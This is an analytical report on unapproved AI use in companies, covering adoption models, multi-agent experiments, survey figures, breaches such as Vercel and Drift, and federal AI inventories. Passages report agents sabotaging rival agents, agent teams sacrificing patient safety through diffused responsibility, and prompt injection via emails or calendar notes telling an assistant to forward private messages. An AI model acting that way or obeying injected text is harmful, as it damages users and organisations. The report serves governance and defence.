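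The equation for AI agents replaces $\kappa$ with a much higher creation rate $\rho$, because agents make it cheap for people to build tools. It also adds $\sigma\phi$, the rate at which the existing stock creates further tools. If $\sigma\phi$ is smaller than $\delta$, the stock settles at

$$X^* = \frac{\rho N}{\delta - \sigma\phi},$$

and if $\sigma\phi$ is larger, it grows without limit.

In Canale and Soulis's illustration, half the employees use unapproved agents after seven months, and each user creates one tool every two months ($\rho$ = 0.5). Their figures imply that existing tools add another 10% to the stock each month. If the company retires only 5%, the stock eventually grows by about 5% a month and doubles every 14 months. Raising retirement to 15% stops the growth but still leaves ten unapproved tools per employee, ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT.

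That result supports the speed view, since better detection prevents runaway growth but leaves a very large stock. Canale and Soulis accept that companies would also need to reduce the creation of new tools, for instance by offering approved alternatives or restricting what agents can install. Slowing employees down is not enough by itself either. If employees in the runaway case created tools at half the rate, the stock would be half as large at every date but would still grow by 5% a month, so the company would reach the same level about 14 months later.

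These values are only illustrative. Canale and Soulis point out that a linear model automatically produces exponential growth, whereas real companies run out of useful tasks, computing budget and staff attention. The model helps identify which quantities matter, but it can't forecast anything.

It also leaves out the speed view's central claim, because it treats the retirement rate as independent of the creation rate. If reviewers can handle only so many tools a month, faster adoption will itself lower the share they retire. To allow for this, suppose that people abandon 2% of unapproved tools a month and that the company can find and retire at most $C$ more. The stock then settles at $(\kappa N - C)/0.02$, or at zero if $C$ is at least as large as $\kappa N$. With invented numbers, the results are:

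| New unapproved tools a month | Company retires none | Company retires up to 10 a month | Company retires up to 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,250 | 750 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |

Speed matters a great deal for a company that can retire 40 tools a month. Going from 50 new tools a month to 100 multiplies its stock of tools by six, and going down to 25 eliminates it. The governance lag appears as a fall in the share of the stock that reviewers retire, from 8% a month to little more than 1% as the pace doubles, though they work just as hard.

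But a company can retire only the tools it finds, and scattered decisions make them harder to find. A company that finds ten tools a month and adds 25 ends up with 750 unapproved tools, more than a company that finds 40 and adds 50. Coordination also removes a larger share of unapproved tools at a moderate pace. A company that can retire 40 tools a month eliminates its entire stock when 25 arrive each month, but only two-fifths of it when 100 arrive. At a very high speed, even a well-coordinated company has to slow down or hire many more reviewers.

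Tools that create tools would strengthen the speed view further. Suppose they add 3% to the stock of unapproved tools each month while people abandon 2%, for net growth of 1%. If staff add another 25 a month and the company can retire 40, it has 15 retirements to spare. That is enough to offset 1% growth in a stock of 1,500, so a smaller stock shrinks and a larger one grows. A short burst of fast adoption could push the stock past 1,500, and it would then keep growing even if adoption returned to its old pace.

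### Experiments that divide the work

Companies rarely change their pace and structure separately, but researchers can do so with AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had data on 400 patients, and their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

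No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated no one unnecessarily would cost $1,445 per patient if it met the safety goal. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. In the team, a manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models from Anthropic's Claude family.

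With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. Neither the number of programs to check nor a shortage of agents to check them can explain this, since each arrangement produced just one program and the team had nine agents.

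Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than the single agent did, noticed harm to patients less often, and tried to fix it less often when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4, and was no longer statistically significant, after the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing.

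That explanation warrants some caution. The researchers used another Claude model to label the behaviours in the transcripts and gave it each run's outcome in advance. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the outcomes may still have influenced its labels. The explanation also worked less well on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The gap there was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other models, and the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

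Srinivasan and colleagues took the data for both jobs from an earlier study that all four of them had also worked on, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That study compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical standards less well. The same gap appeared in a sample of results that people labelled without knowing whether a team or a single agent had produced them. The teams' better business results may be part of the reason organisations divide work this way.

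Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap without reducing the team's workload. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coding agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, this brought every model's team up to the level of single agents. The researchers also compared the teams with a single agent whose instructions stressed safety, so the lead's success wasn't just due to mentioning safety more often.

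The researchers also had agents review each other's work, told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and required coding agents to report concerns to the manager. None of these apparently similar measures reliably closed the gap. The last failure counts against the idea that a central office is enough, because the manager was a central authority with a reporting line. An authority that waits for reports depends on somebody noticing the problem first, while the safety lead had to examine the whole system.

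Putting one agent in charge doesn't always help. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Agents in larger groups completed a smaller share of the code changes they proposed, especially with older models. Naming one agent "CEO" and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference. The CEO's job was to hand out work, not to check and repair the combined result.

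### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to separate departments, where each agent works for a different person and those people's requests compete. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. Both had the same users, requests and shared resource. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

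| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

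In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group order or booking for which one user had made a specific request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did. When the agents sharing the computing budget could not message each other, they achieved 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

The failures with the computing budget look much like diffusion of responsibility. As team size rose from four users to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

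The clinic results show that scattered agents can do well without anybody in charge. Many agents offered urgent patients substitutes for a same-day appointment, such as a place on a waiting list. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions, including a rule against such substitutes, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's rate. Better information might not have achieved this. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived piecemeal, at least one agent had all of them in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed. Messaging didn't reliably help either. With four of the five models, teams that couldn't message did at least as well as teams that could.

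The group orders offer some support for the speed view. The user's request was nearly always on its way to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before reading it. The researchers reran failed attempts with a short forced delay, which blocked ordering until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failures and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% when the attempts were rerun unchanged. Central control, in which only a lead agent could place the order, was no better than an unchanged rerun.

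It is uncertain how much any of this applies to departments, but the experiments are fairly direct evidence for companies whose staff already have personal agents. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, but that agents working for different employees may come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. Paliskara and colleagues simulated this kind of contact.

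Departments might coordinate better or worse than agents do. Their staff remember past dealings and can talk over lunch, which should help. But departments also have budgets and reputations to defend, which may make them less cooperative than the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, which all shared a goal. Developers train agents to stick to their assigned task, so agents may ignore problems outside it more readily than people would. Diffusion of responsibility comes from research on human bystanders, though, so it isn't unique to software.

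Results can also change from one model to the next. In another experiment, Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents began by sabotaging their rivals. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. An estimate of the harm from divided control may therefore be out of date within a year.

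These experiments show that dividing control can cause failures even when the workload stays the same. They don't show whether division or speed matters more, because neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues set out to vary the pace of work. Researchers could test this next by doubling the number of requests, first with one coordinator and then with separate agents, and comparing the damage.

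### Where the two views predict different outcomes

Both views imply that adding tools without adding reviewers leaves more tools unreviewed, and that nobody can review a tool they don't know about. Someone who believes fragmentation is dangerous can also accept that slower adoption reduces the harm if nothing else changes. The views differ on what happens when a company changes only its pace or only its structure.

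Suppose a company halves its pace of deployment but still lets every department choose its own AI tools. If speed is the underlying cause, reviewers should catch up and most hidden use should disappear. If fragmentation is a separate cause, the number of hidden tools should fall, but they should remain about the same share of all tools. Now suppose a company keeps its pace but gives someone a full list of its tools and the authority to act on it. If speed is the underlying cause, that person should soon be overwhelmed. If fragmentation is a separate cause, oversight should clearly improve, at least at a moderate pace.

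If speed fully explained fragmentation, organisations that adopt AI cautiously should have little hidden use. The Australian operators are partial evidence against this. Fast adoption may still make fragmentation worse, a weaker claim that the capacity model and EY's figure on bypassed controls both support.

A temporary freeze on new tools would be a clearer test, provided staff complied. In the capacity model, a company that adds 50 unapproved tools a month and can retire 40 a month has a stock of 500, which a freeze would clear in about 11 months. A company that adds tools at the same rate but can't find any of them has a stock of 2,500, and would still have about 2,000 after an 11-month freeze.

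## How much AI use goes unseen and what harm has followed

Testing these predictions requires counting the AI use that an organisation can't see. Most published counts come from asking employees, who know what they use but may not know what their employer has approved. Some would also rather not disclose their use.

### What employees report

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of these, 32,352 were employed. The accounting firm KPMG helped pay for the study, and a University of Melbourne team carried it out independently.

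Among survey respondents who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that contravene policies or guidelines (13% "rarely" and 31% "sometimes" or more often). Almost half (48%) said they had put company information into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to. Respondents were also asked how they access AI tools for work and could pick several answers. Free public tools were the most common answer (70%), followed by tools from the employer (42%).

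Canale and Soulis quote the 44% as a share of employees, but it may be a share of only the 73% of surveyed workers who use AI at work. If so, about 32% of all workers in the survey have broken a policy with AI, and about 23% do so more than rarely. The survey's workers also include self-employed people (16%) and business owners (7%), who have no employer to hide anything from.

None of these answers measures shadow AI exactly. Pasting a client's file into an approved assistant may break a policy, while using an unapproved chatbot doesn't if the company has no policy. In the survey, 34% of respondents said their organisation had neither a policy nor guidance on generative AI. Rule-breaking and risky uploads were most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where there was no policy (33%). This may be partly because any use violates a ban. Companies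 with a lot of AI use may also be more likely to write rules about it, so the difference doesn't show that bans make people behave worse.

A survey for the computer maker Lenovo covered 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries in December 2025 and January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. According to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, more than 70% used AI every week and only 1% never used it for work. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between one-fifth and one-third used AI "outside the influence and governance of the IT function".

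Both articles give that range without the question respondents were asked, so the spread could reflect differences between countries, tools or ways of asking. HRD also reports that 22% of AI users said their employer provides no AI tools. These users must be getting AI elsewhere, and they alone could account for the bottom of the range. Some of their employers may know this and not mind.

Older figures are much higher. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. The older and newer figures count different things, so they do not contradict each other.

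| Figure | Who is counted | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | AI users in the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey | Bringing their own AI tools to work |
| 70% | People who use AI at work, in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues | Using free public tools, whether or not the employer allows them |
| 44% | The same people | Having broken a policy or guideline with AI, even if rarely |
| 31% | The same people | Doing so sometimes or more often |
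| About 23% | All workers in that survey | Doing so sometimes or more often |
| 20% to 33% | Employees of large organisations in Lenovo's survey | Using AI outside the IT department's governance |

Surveys can also misstate AI use. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may under-report bad behaviour even in an anonymous survey. But people who join online survey panels are probably more comfortable with technology than the average worker, which would inflate the figures for AI use.

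The sponsors also have commercial interests. KPMG advises companies on governing AI, and Lenovo sells managed computers and workplace services. Lenovo's report recommends a standard AI interface across a company's devices. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they can affect which ones are put in the headline. "Almost half of employees break the rules" and "three in ten AI users break them more than rarely" describe the same data. A software vendor cited by Canale and Soulis found that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI, but it studied customers who had already bought its product for discovering hidden AI. Network data, such as those published by the security firm Netskope, don't depend on people reporting their AI use honestly, but they also cover only the firm's own customers.

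It seems reasonable to estimate that a fifth to a third of staff at large employers use AI outside official oversight. This estimate counts people, so the share of AI use that is hidden could be much smaller if most of them use an unapproved chatbot once a month, or larger if the heaviest users are the ones avoiding the IT department. The interviews with Australian operators also show that hidden use exists almost everywhere, but not how much of it there is.

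### What a detector can find

Software can detect AI directly, without anyone having to ask people about it. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows laptops, designed to scan once an hour. It looks mainly for programs that contact a known AI service and run commands on the machine. It uses a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 addresses of AI services. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice about company policy but doesn't block anything.

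Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads. The agents were scripts that contacted AI services or stand-ins for them and ran harmless commands, without getting any real work from a model. Three of the ordinary workloads were copies of the agent scripts that contacted a non-AI service instead, such as a public library of software packages. They ran everything five times.

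The detector found all 12 agents in most of the runs, though it found two of them in only three runs out of five. It flagged none of the nine ordinary workloads. A simpler rule, which looked for programs that hold a secure connection and run commands, flagged all three copies but also an ordinary software installation. An agent and a routine script can behave identically, so a company that wants to count agents needs an up-to-date list of AI services.

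Those results overstate how well the detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They changed two of its rules after seeing its errors on the same test, and each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. Nine workloads are also very few. Even if they were a fair sample of office software, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third.

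One agent contacted the AI service every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes. The detector reported the agent in 15 scans (38%, with a margin of error from 23% to 54%). The agent had a connection open in only 18 of the 40 scans, so the detector did fairly well when there was a connection to detect.

How much this matters depends on how often people use the agent. Suppose an employee runs a similar one for an hour each working day and the company scans hourly, giving it about five chances a week to catch the agent. If each scan independently has a 38% chance of success, at least one will succeed in about 90% of weeks. Someone who runs the agent only once, for an hour, will more likely than not go unnoticed. These odds apply to an AI service that is easy to recognise. For some others, the detector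 can identify the service only during the first one to five minutes of a connection, so an hourly scan will often miss a long connection.

False alarms matter just as much for anyone who wants a total. If 100 out of 1,000 laptops had such an agent at work during a scan, the scan would find 38 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 4% of the other 900, it would add 36 false alarms, and the company would count 74 agents. That total is not far from the true 100, but nearly half of the flagged laptops would have no agent at work. A detector like this can give a company somewhere to start looking, but Canale and Soulis did not run it across a company, so their study gives no estimate of how common unapproved agents are.

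### The Vercel breach

An early warning about hidden use came in 2023, when Samsung banned generative AI tools after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. More recent incidents involve software that could access company accounts or run commands, so they are a better test of the argument about fragmentation.

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed a breach that, according to Vercel (2026), began at Context.ai, which made an AI tool that one Vercel employee used. An attacker who had broken into Context.ai took over the employee's Google work account and then the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved into Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had stored there and not marked as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and keys to other services, so Vercel told the affected customers to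 replace them. Vercel later found a small number of further victims and closed the incident in October.

Context.ai's statement, *Security Update* (2026), explains how the tool got access. In June 2025 the company released an office suite for consumers, with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. This was an access grant of the kind described earlier, and the attacker appears to have used the stolen key that came with it. The security company Trend Micro traces the theft to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026.

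It is not entirely clear that the tool was unsanctioned. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so there was no contract for anyone at Vercel to approve. But neither company says that the employee broke a rule, and Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the grant. Context.ai has an interest in drawing attention to those settings, just as Vercel has an interest in describing the attacker as highly sophisticated. The two accounts agree on the basic sequence of events, which doesn't depend on either point.

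Forrester's post *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers exploited a gap in definitions rather than in procurement. An office that only reviews purchases would have had nothing to review, but one that also controls access grants could have stopped this breach by requiring an administrator's approval before any outside service gets such broad permissions. It could also have searched for the grant afterwards. Vercel published the app's identifier and urged administrators elsewhere to look for it, because the compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

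A contract with Context.ai might not have helped much. Context.ai detected the intrusion in March and told one customer that it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' access keys as well, so it could not have warned customers about that theft earlier.

The speed of deployment had little to do with this incident, at least on Vercel's side. One employee signed up for one tool, and a slower official roll-out of AI would not have prevented that. Malware, a stolen key and readable settings are ordinary security problems, and they mattered much more. A calendar app with the same permissions would have given the attacker the same opening. AI contributed mainly by giving the employee a reason to grant broad access, since an assistant meant to work across all of someone's applications needs access to all of them.

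### The Drift token theft

The theft of access keys from Drift in August 2025 began in a similar way, but companies had mostly chosen the tool openly. Drift is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let clients connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Google's threat researchers reported that attackers used stolen Drift keys to copy data from clients' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched the data for passwords and more keys. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

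Salesloft later said the intruder had been in its code repository between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active connection between Drift and Salesforce. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. It also accepted responsibility for its choice of tools.

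For companies like Cloudflare, Drift was a sanctioned tool from an established supplier, and a central review would very likely have approved it. The initial failure was at the supplier, so no way of organizing the client's departments would have prevented the breach. Coordination could still have reduced the damage. A reviewer might have asked why a chatbot needed to read so many records, or why customers' support messages contained live passwords. After the theft, a company with a list of its connections could quickly find out what Drift had been able to reach.

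The Drift breach therefore counts against treating unapproved tools as the main danger. It fits the argument about combinations better, because the harm came from connecting a chatbot to a customer database, and each was useful and reasonably safe by itself. There is little sign of haste, since Drift had been on the market for years before the theft. The breach also shows the risk of many companies relying on one supplier, and that risk would have been the same if all 700 had chosen Drift through a careful central process.

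### OpenClaw on work machines

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can install on their own computers, connect to their accounts and leave to carry out tasks. It spread quickly in early 2026, and some people installed it on computers they used for work. Users can add skills from ClawHub, the registry mentioned earlier.

The OECD incident database entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* describes flaws that let outsiders bypass the agent's login checks or plant malicious text in its logs. It also reports that Meta and other large technology companies banned the agent because they feared privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. It lists stolen credentials and malware infections among the harms that had already happened. However, the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, which the OECD does not present as its official view. It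 also does not identify any company that suffered a breach because an employee had installed OpenClaw.

That makes this the weakest evidence of harm among these cases. A ban shows that a company was worried, and it can have good reason to worry before anything has gone wrong. The bans also show that central authority can act quickly on a tool that hardly anyone had heard of a few weeks earlier. Where OpenClaw ran on company machines, an employee had generally chosen and installed it, so it is a clear example of AI entering a company without a purchase. Whether installing it broke the rules before the bans would depend on each company's software policy.

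A company can enforce a ban on AI tools only to the extent that it can find them. If staff can install programs freely, the company needs either a detector like the one Canale and Soulis built, which doesn't catch everything, or limits on what people can install. A company that coordinates its AI adoption could do either, and would at least know whom to ask.

OpenClaw is also the best example for the view that the risk comes from speed. The agent reached people's machines within weeks, while the cautious operators in Australia plan in cycles of years, so even a well-run review office would have started behind. The relevant speed was how fast individuals could install it, which a company can't reduce by buying AI more slowly. The flaw in the login check was an ordinary software defect, but it was more serious because an agent like this may have access to someone's email and files and can run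 commands, so anyone who controls the agent can do the same.

### What the breach-cost figures show

The most widely quoted figures on harm come from IBM's annual study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at each organisation, and IBM funded the study and analysed the results. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million.

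According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 43% of the organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% in the previous edition. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million a year earlier. About half the incidents led to lost or compromised data, 42% disrupted operations, and roughly one in five led to a regulatory fine. The law firm Baker Donelson reports the same costs and percentages in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

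Closer checking probably doesn't explain the rise from 20% to 43%, because the share of companies that regularly check for unsanctioned AI fell from 34% to 29%. But each edition studies different organisations, and more people were using AI by the second. If a third of a company's staff use unapproved chatbots, some of its security incidents will involve shadow AI even if shadow AI didn't cause them.

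An earlier figure, still widely cited, comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which found that organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach than those with low levels or none. The newer numbers allow a different, rough comparison. If 43% of breaches cost $5.39 million on average and all breaches averaged $4.99 million, the other 57% averaged about $4.69 million, or about $700,000 less.

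The two figures compare different groups, so neither confirms the other. The same calculation with the previous edition's numbers (a 20% share, $4.63 million and an overall average of $4.44 million) gives a gap of only about $240,000. By this method, the extra cost of shadow AI nearly tripled in a year. The other method has no newer figure to compare. A single cost figure for shadow AI is therefore unclear unless the groups being compared are named.

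Organisations with shadow AI may differ from the others in ways that affect breach costs, such as country, so the gap between the groups doesn't show that shadow AI caused it. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million. Suppose that breaches elsewhere cost about $4 million and that shadow AI adds nothing to the cost. If American organisations made up 18% of the shadow-AI group and 9% of the others, breaches in the shadow-AI group would still cost about $675,000 more on average, which is nearly the whole gap. Company size, industry and the number of systems a company runs could have similar effects, since a large and complicated organisation probably has more hidden tools and more expensive breaches.

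A high breach cost could also lead to the discovery of shadow AI, rather than result from its use. After an expensive breach, a company is likely to bring in investigators who search everything, and they may find unapproved tools that a cheaper investigation would have missed. Their fees are also part of the breach's cost. Two equally bad breaches at equally disorganised companies could then end up in different groups only because one company looked more carefully.

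ComplexDiscovery lists further weaknesses. The sample was not random, the researchers estimated the costs instead of taking them from accounts, and they did not check whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. The study also measures each factor in isolation. IBM sells the kind of security products that look beneficial in the study, which is a reason to read the results with care but does not by itself bias them in a known direction.

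Some of IBM's findings support the explanation that ordinary security failures are to blame. About a fifth of the organisations had a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, and the most common causes were compromised connections or plug-ins and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from structural weaknesses in the company's systems rather than flaws in a particular model. It adds that 92% of the organisations with such a breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, but only 40% of all the organisations in the study had access controls on their AI models and data, so lacking them was already normal. These figures also cover attacks on AI that the company may have fully approved, so they don't measure breaches involving shadow AI.

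A more basic limitation is that every organisation in the study had suffered a breach. The data can show how costs vary among breaches, but not whether hidden AI makes a breach more likely. A company deciding what to do about hidden AI needs to know both. Finding out would require recording the unapproved tools at similar companies before any breach, then following those companies over time, including the ones that are never breached. Comparing the same company before and after it brought its access grants under control would be better still, provided it did not tighten the rest of its security at the same time.

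## The case for a single intake process

Supporters of central intake want to reduce hidden AI use, even without knowing exactly how much harm it does. They would put every proposed use through the same process, whether the tool is bought, free or part of an update to older software, and nobody would switch a tool on until it was on the organization's list of AI tools.

A single intake process can centralise the rules and records without centralising every decision. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in US federal agencies, currently through its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory and tracks the riskiest uses, but it lets trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a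 particular use.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the sales team at the imagined firm wants an assistant that joins video calls, writes summaries and drafts follow-up emails. When installed, it requests access to the user's mailbox and calendar. If the firm's AI adoption were fragmented, a salesperson would click "allow" and start using the assistant that afternoon.

With central intake, a team first submits a request listing the task, the tool's users, the data it will handle, the access it requires and the manager responsible for it. The intake office then searches its inventory and past decisions. It may find that marketing already pays for a similar tool, or that the office rejected the same tool in the spring because the vendor kept recordings indefinitely.

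That search keeps teams from deciding the same question independently, because a recorded refusal applies to every team until someone has new evidence. Organisations don't keep such records automatically. *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

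Next, the office decides how much scrutiny the request needs. OMB reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assistant is low-risk by that test. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists transcribing meetings, scheduling them and sorting email among 20 everyday uses that an agency may report once for all its offices.

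A tool that only writes summaries could still read every password reset and salary letter in a mailbox. The Vercel breach began with an office tool that had broad access to one employee's account. It makes sense to sort requests by what the tool can access as well as by what its output will be used to decide. At federal agencies, a low-impact label doesn't exempt a tool from security checks, because OMB leaves the separate security authorisation for information systems in place.

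The office then checks the data, the permissions and the vendor. For the data, it needs to know what the assistant will record, where the vendor will store it and for how long. Transcripts are also new documents that someone may have to keep. For federal agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. But a transcript may become one if staff circulate it or rely on it in a decision, and the agency can then destroy it only under an approved schedule.

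The permissions check probably limits damage the most. The assistant needs call times, so read-only access to its users' calendars is reasonable. It doesn't need access to their mail, because a salesperson can paste a drafted follow-up into a message. If it had full access to a mailbox, a stranger could hide instructions in an email telling it to forward private messages, and it might follow them. Li and colleagues studied similar attacks.

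At this point the office can also check for risky combinations of tools that no single team would notice. Suppose the support team has an agent that reads calendar notes and updates customer records. If the meeting assistant could write to calendars, a caller's remark could end up in a note that the support team's agent treats as an instruction. Giving the meeting assistant read-only access to calendars prevents this.

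The vendor check covers the company's security record, its suppliers, how soon it must tell customers about a breach or a change of model, and what it may do with the data. OMB advises agencies to use contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission.

The office approves a three-month trial for 30 people, with read-only access to their calendars and no access to their mail. A manager signs to accept the remaining risk. OMB requires a similar signature for high-impact AI, and the person signing must see comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system. Agencies may run a small, short trial without all the usual safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks it centrally.

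The assistant now goes into the inventory. The entry lists the assistant's vendor, purpose, users, exact permissions and next review date, and names an owner who has to act if something goes wrong. Recording the owner's post as well as their name helps in case they leave.

Two months into the trial, the vendor adds a function that sends follow-up emails without anyone reading them first. OMB calls a change like this a "significant modification", meaning an update to the AI, or to how people use it, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies must have procedures for reassessing high-impact AI after such a change. At the imagined firm, the owner reports the new function and the office keeps it switched off until someone reviews it.

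Then the vendor announces a breach. The office looks up the assistant's entry, cancels its access to the 30 calendars and tells the vendor to delete the recordings. It keeps the entry and marks it as withdrawn, so investigators can see what the tool could access and the next team that asks for it can learn what happened. Federal agencies must likewise keep a retired use in their inventory for one more year.

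Supporters can also argue that a single process saves time. In GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, an expert panellist blames slow approvals partly on decentralised decisions, because different officials ask for different information about the same kind of tool. The panellist thinks centralising more decisions could speed up approvals, although a long queue could still tempt people to avoid the process.

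### What the federal inventories count

Federal agencies offer the best public evidence on how such lists work in practice. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the latest inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 105% more than in 2024. Brookings calculated growth of 69% from almost the same 2025 total. The rates differ because Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply a starting count of about 2,130.

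Many of the listed uses are not in operation. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired roughly 9% of the total, so about 40% would still be in development or purchase. The total excludes the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that the department had 378 uses in February 2026.

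NASA's entries show how loosely the totals track actual use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of fiscal year 2022 inventories, lists NASA as one of the two agencies with the most AI uses. NASA then disclosed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in NASA's strategy or use of AI, and that the new inventory included research projects the agency had not previously reported.

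The government-wide figures are equally odd. GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses for 2022, while Brookings' figures imply about 720 for 2023. Federal use of AI is very unlikely to have fallen by 40% in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The two counts cover different agencies and probably apply different rules. Use has surely grown since then, but the inventories are a poor guide to how fast.

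### What auditors found

GAO found in 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate AI inventories. Some left out required details, such as whether a use was in planning or in operation. Two listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

Later reviews have had mixed results. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the information that OMB requires, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had not listed all its uses of AI. GAO recommended quality checks on the entries and clearer messages to staff about what to report, and the IRS agreed. GAO has also told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs had not yet updated its inventory as GAO had recommended.

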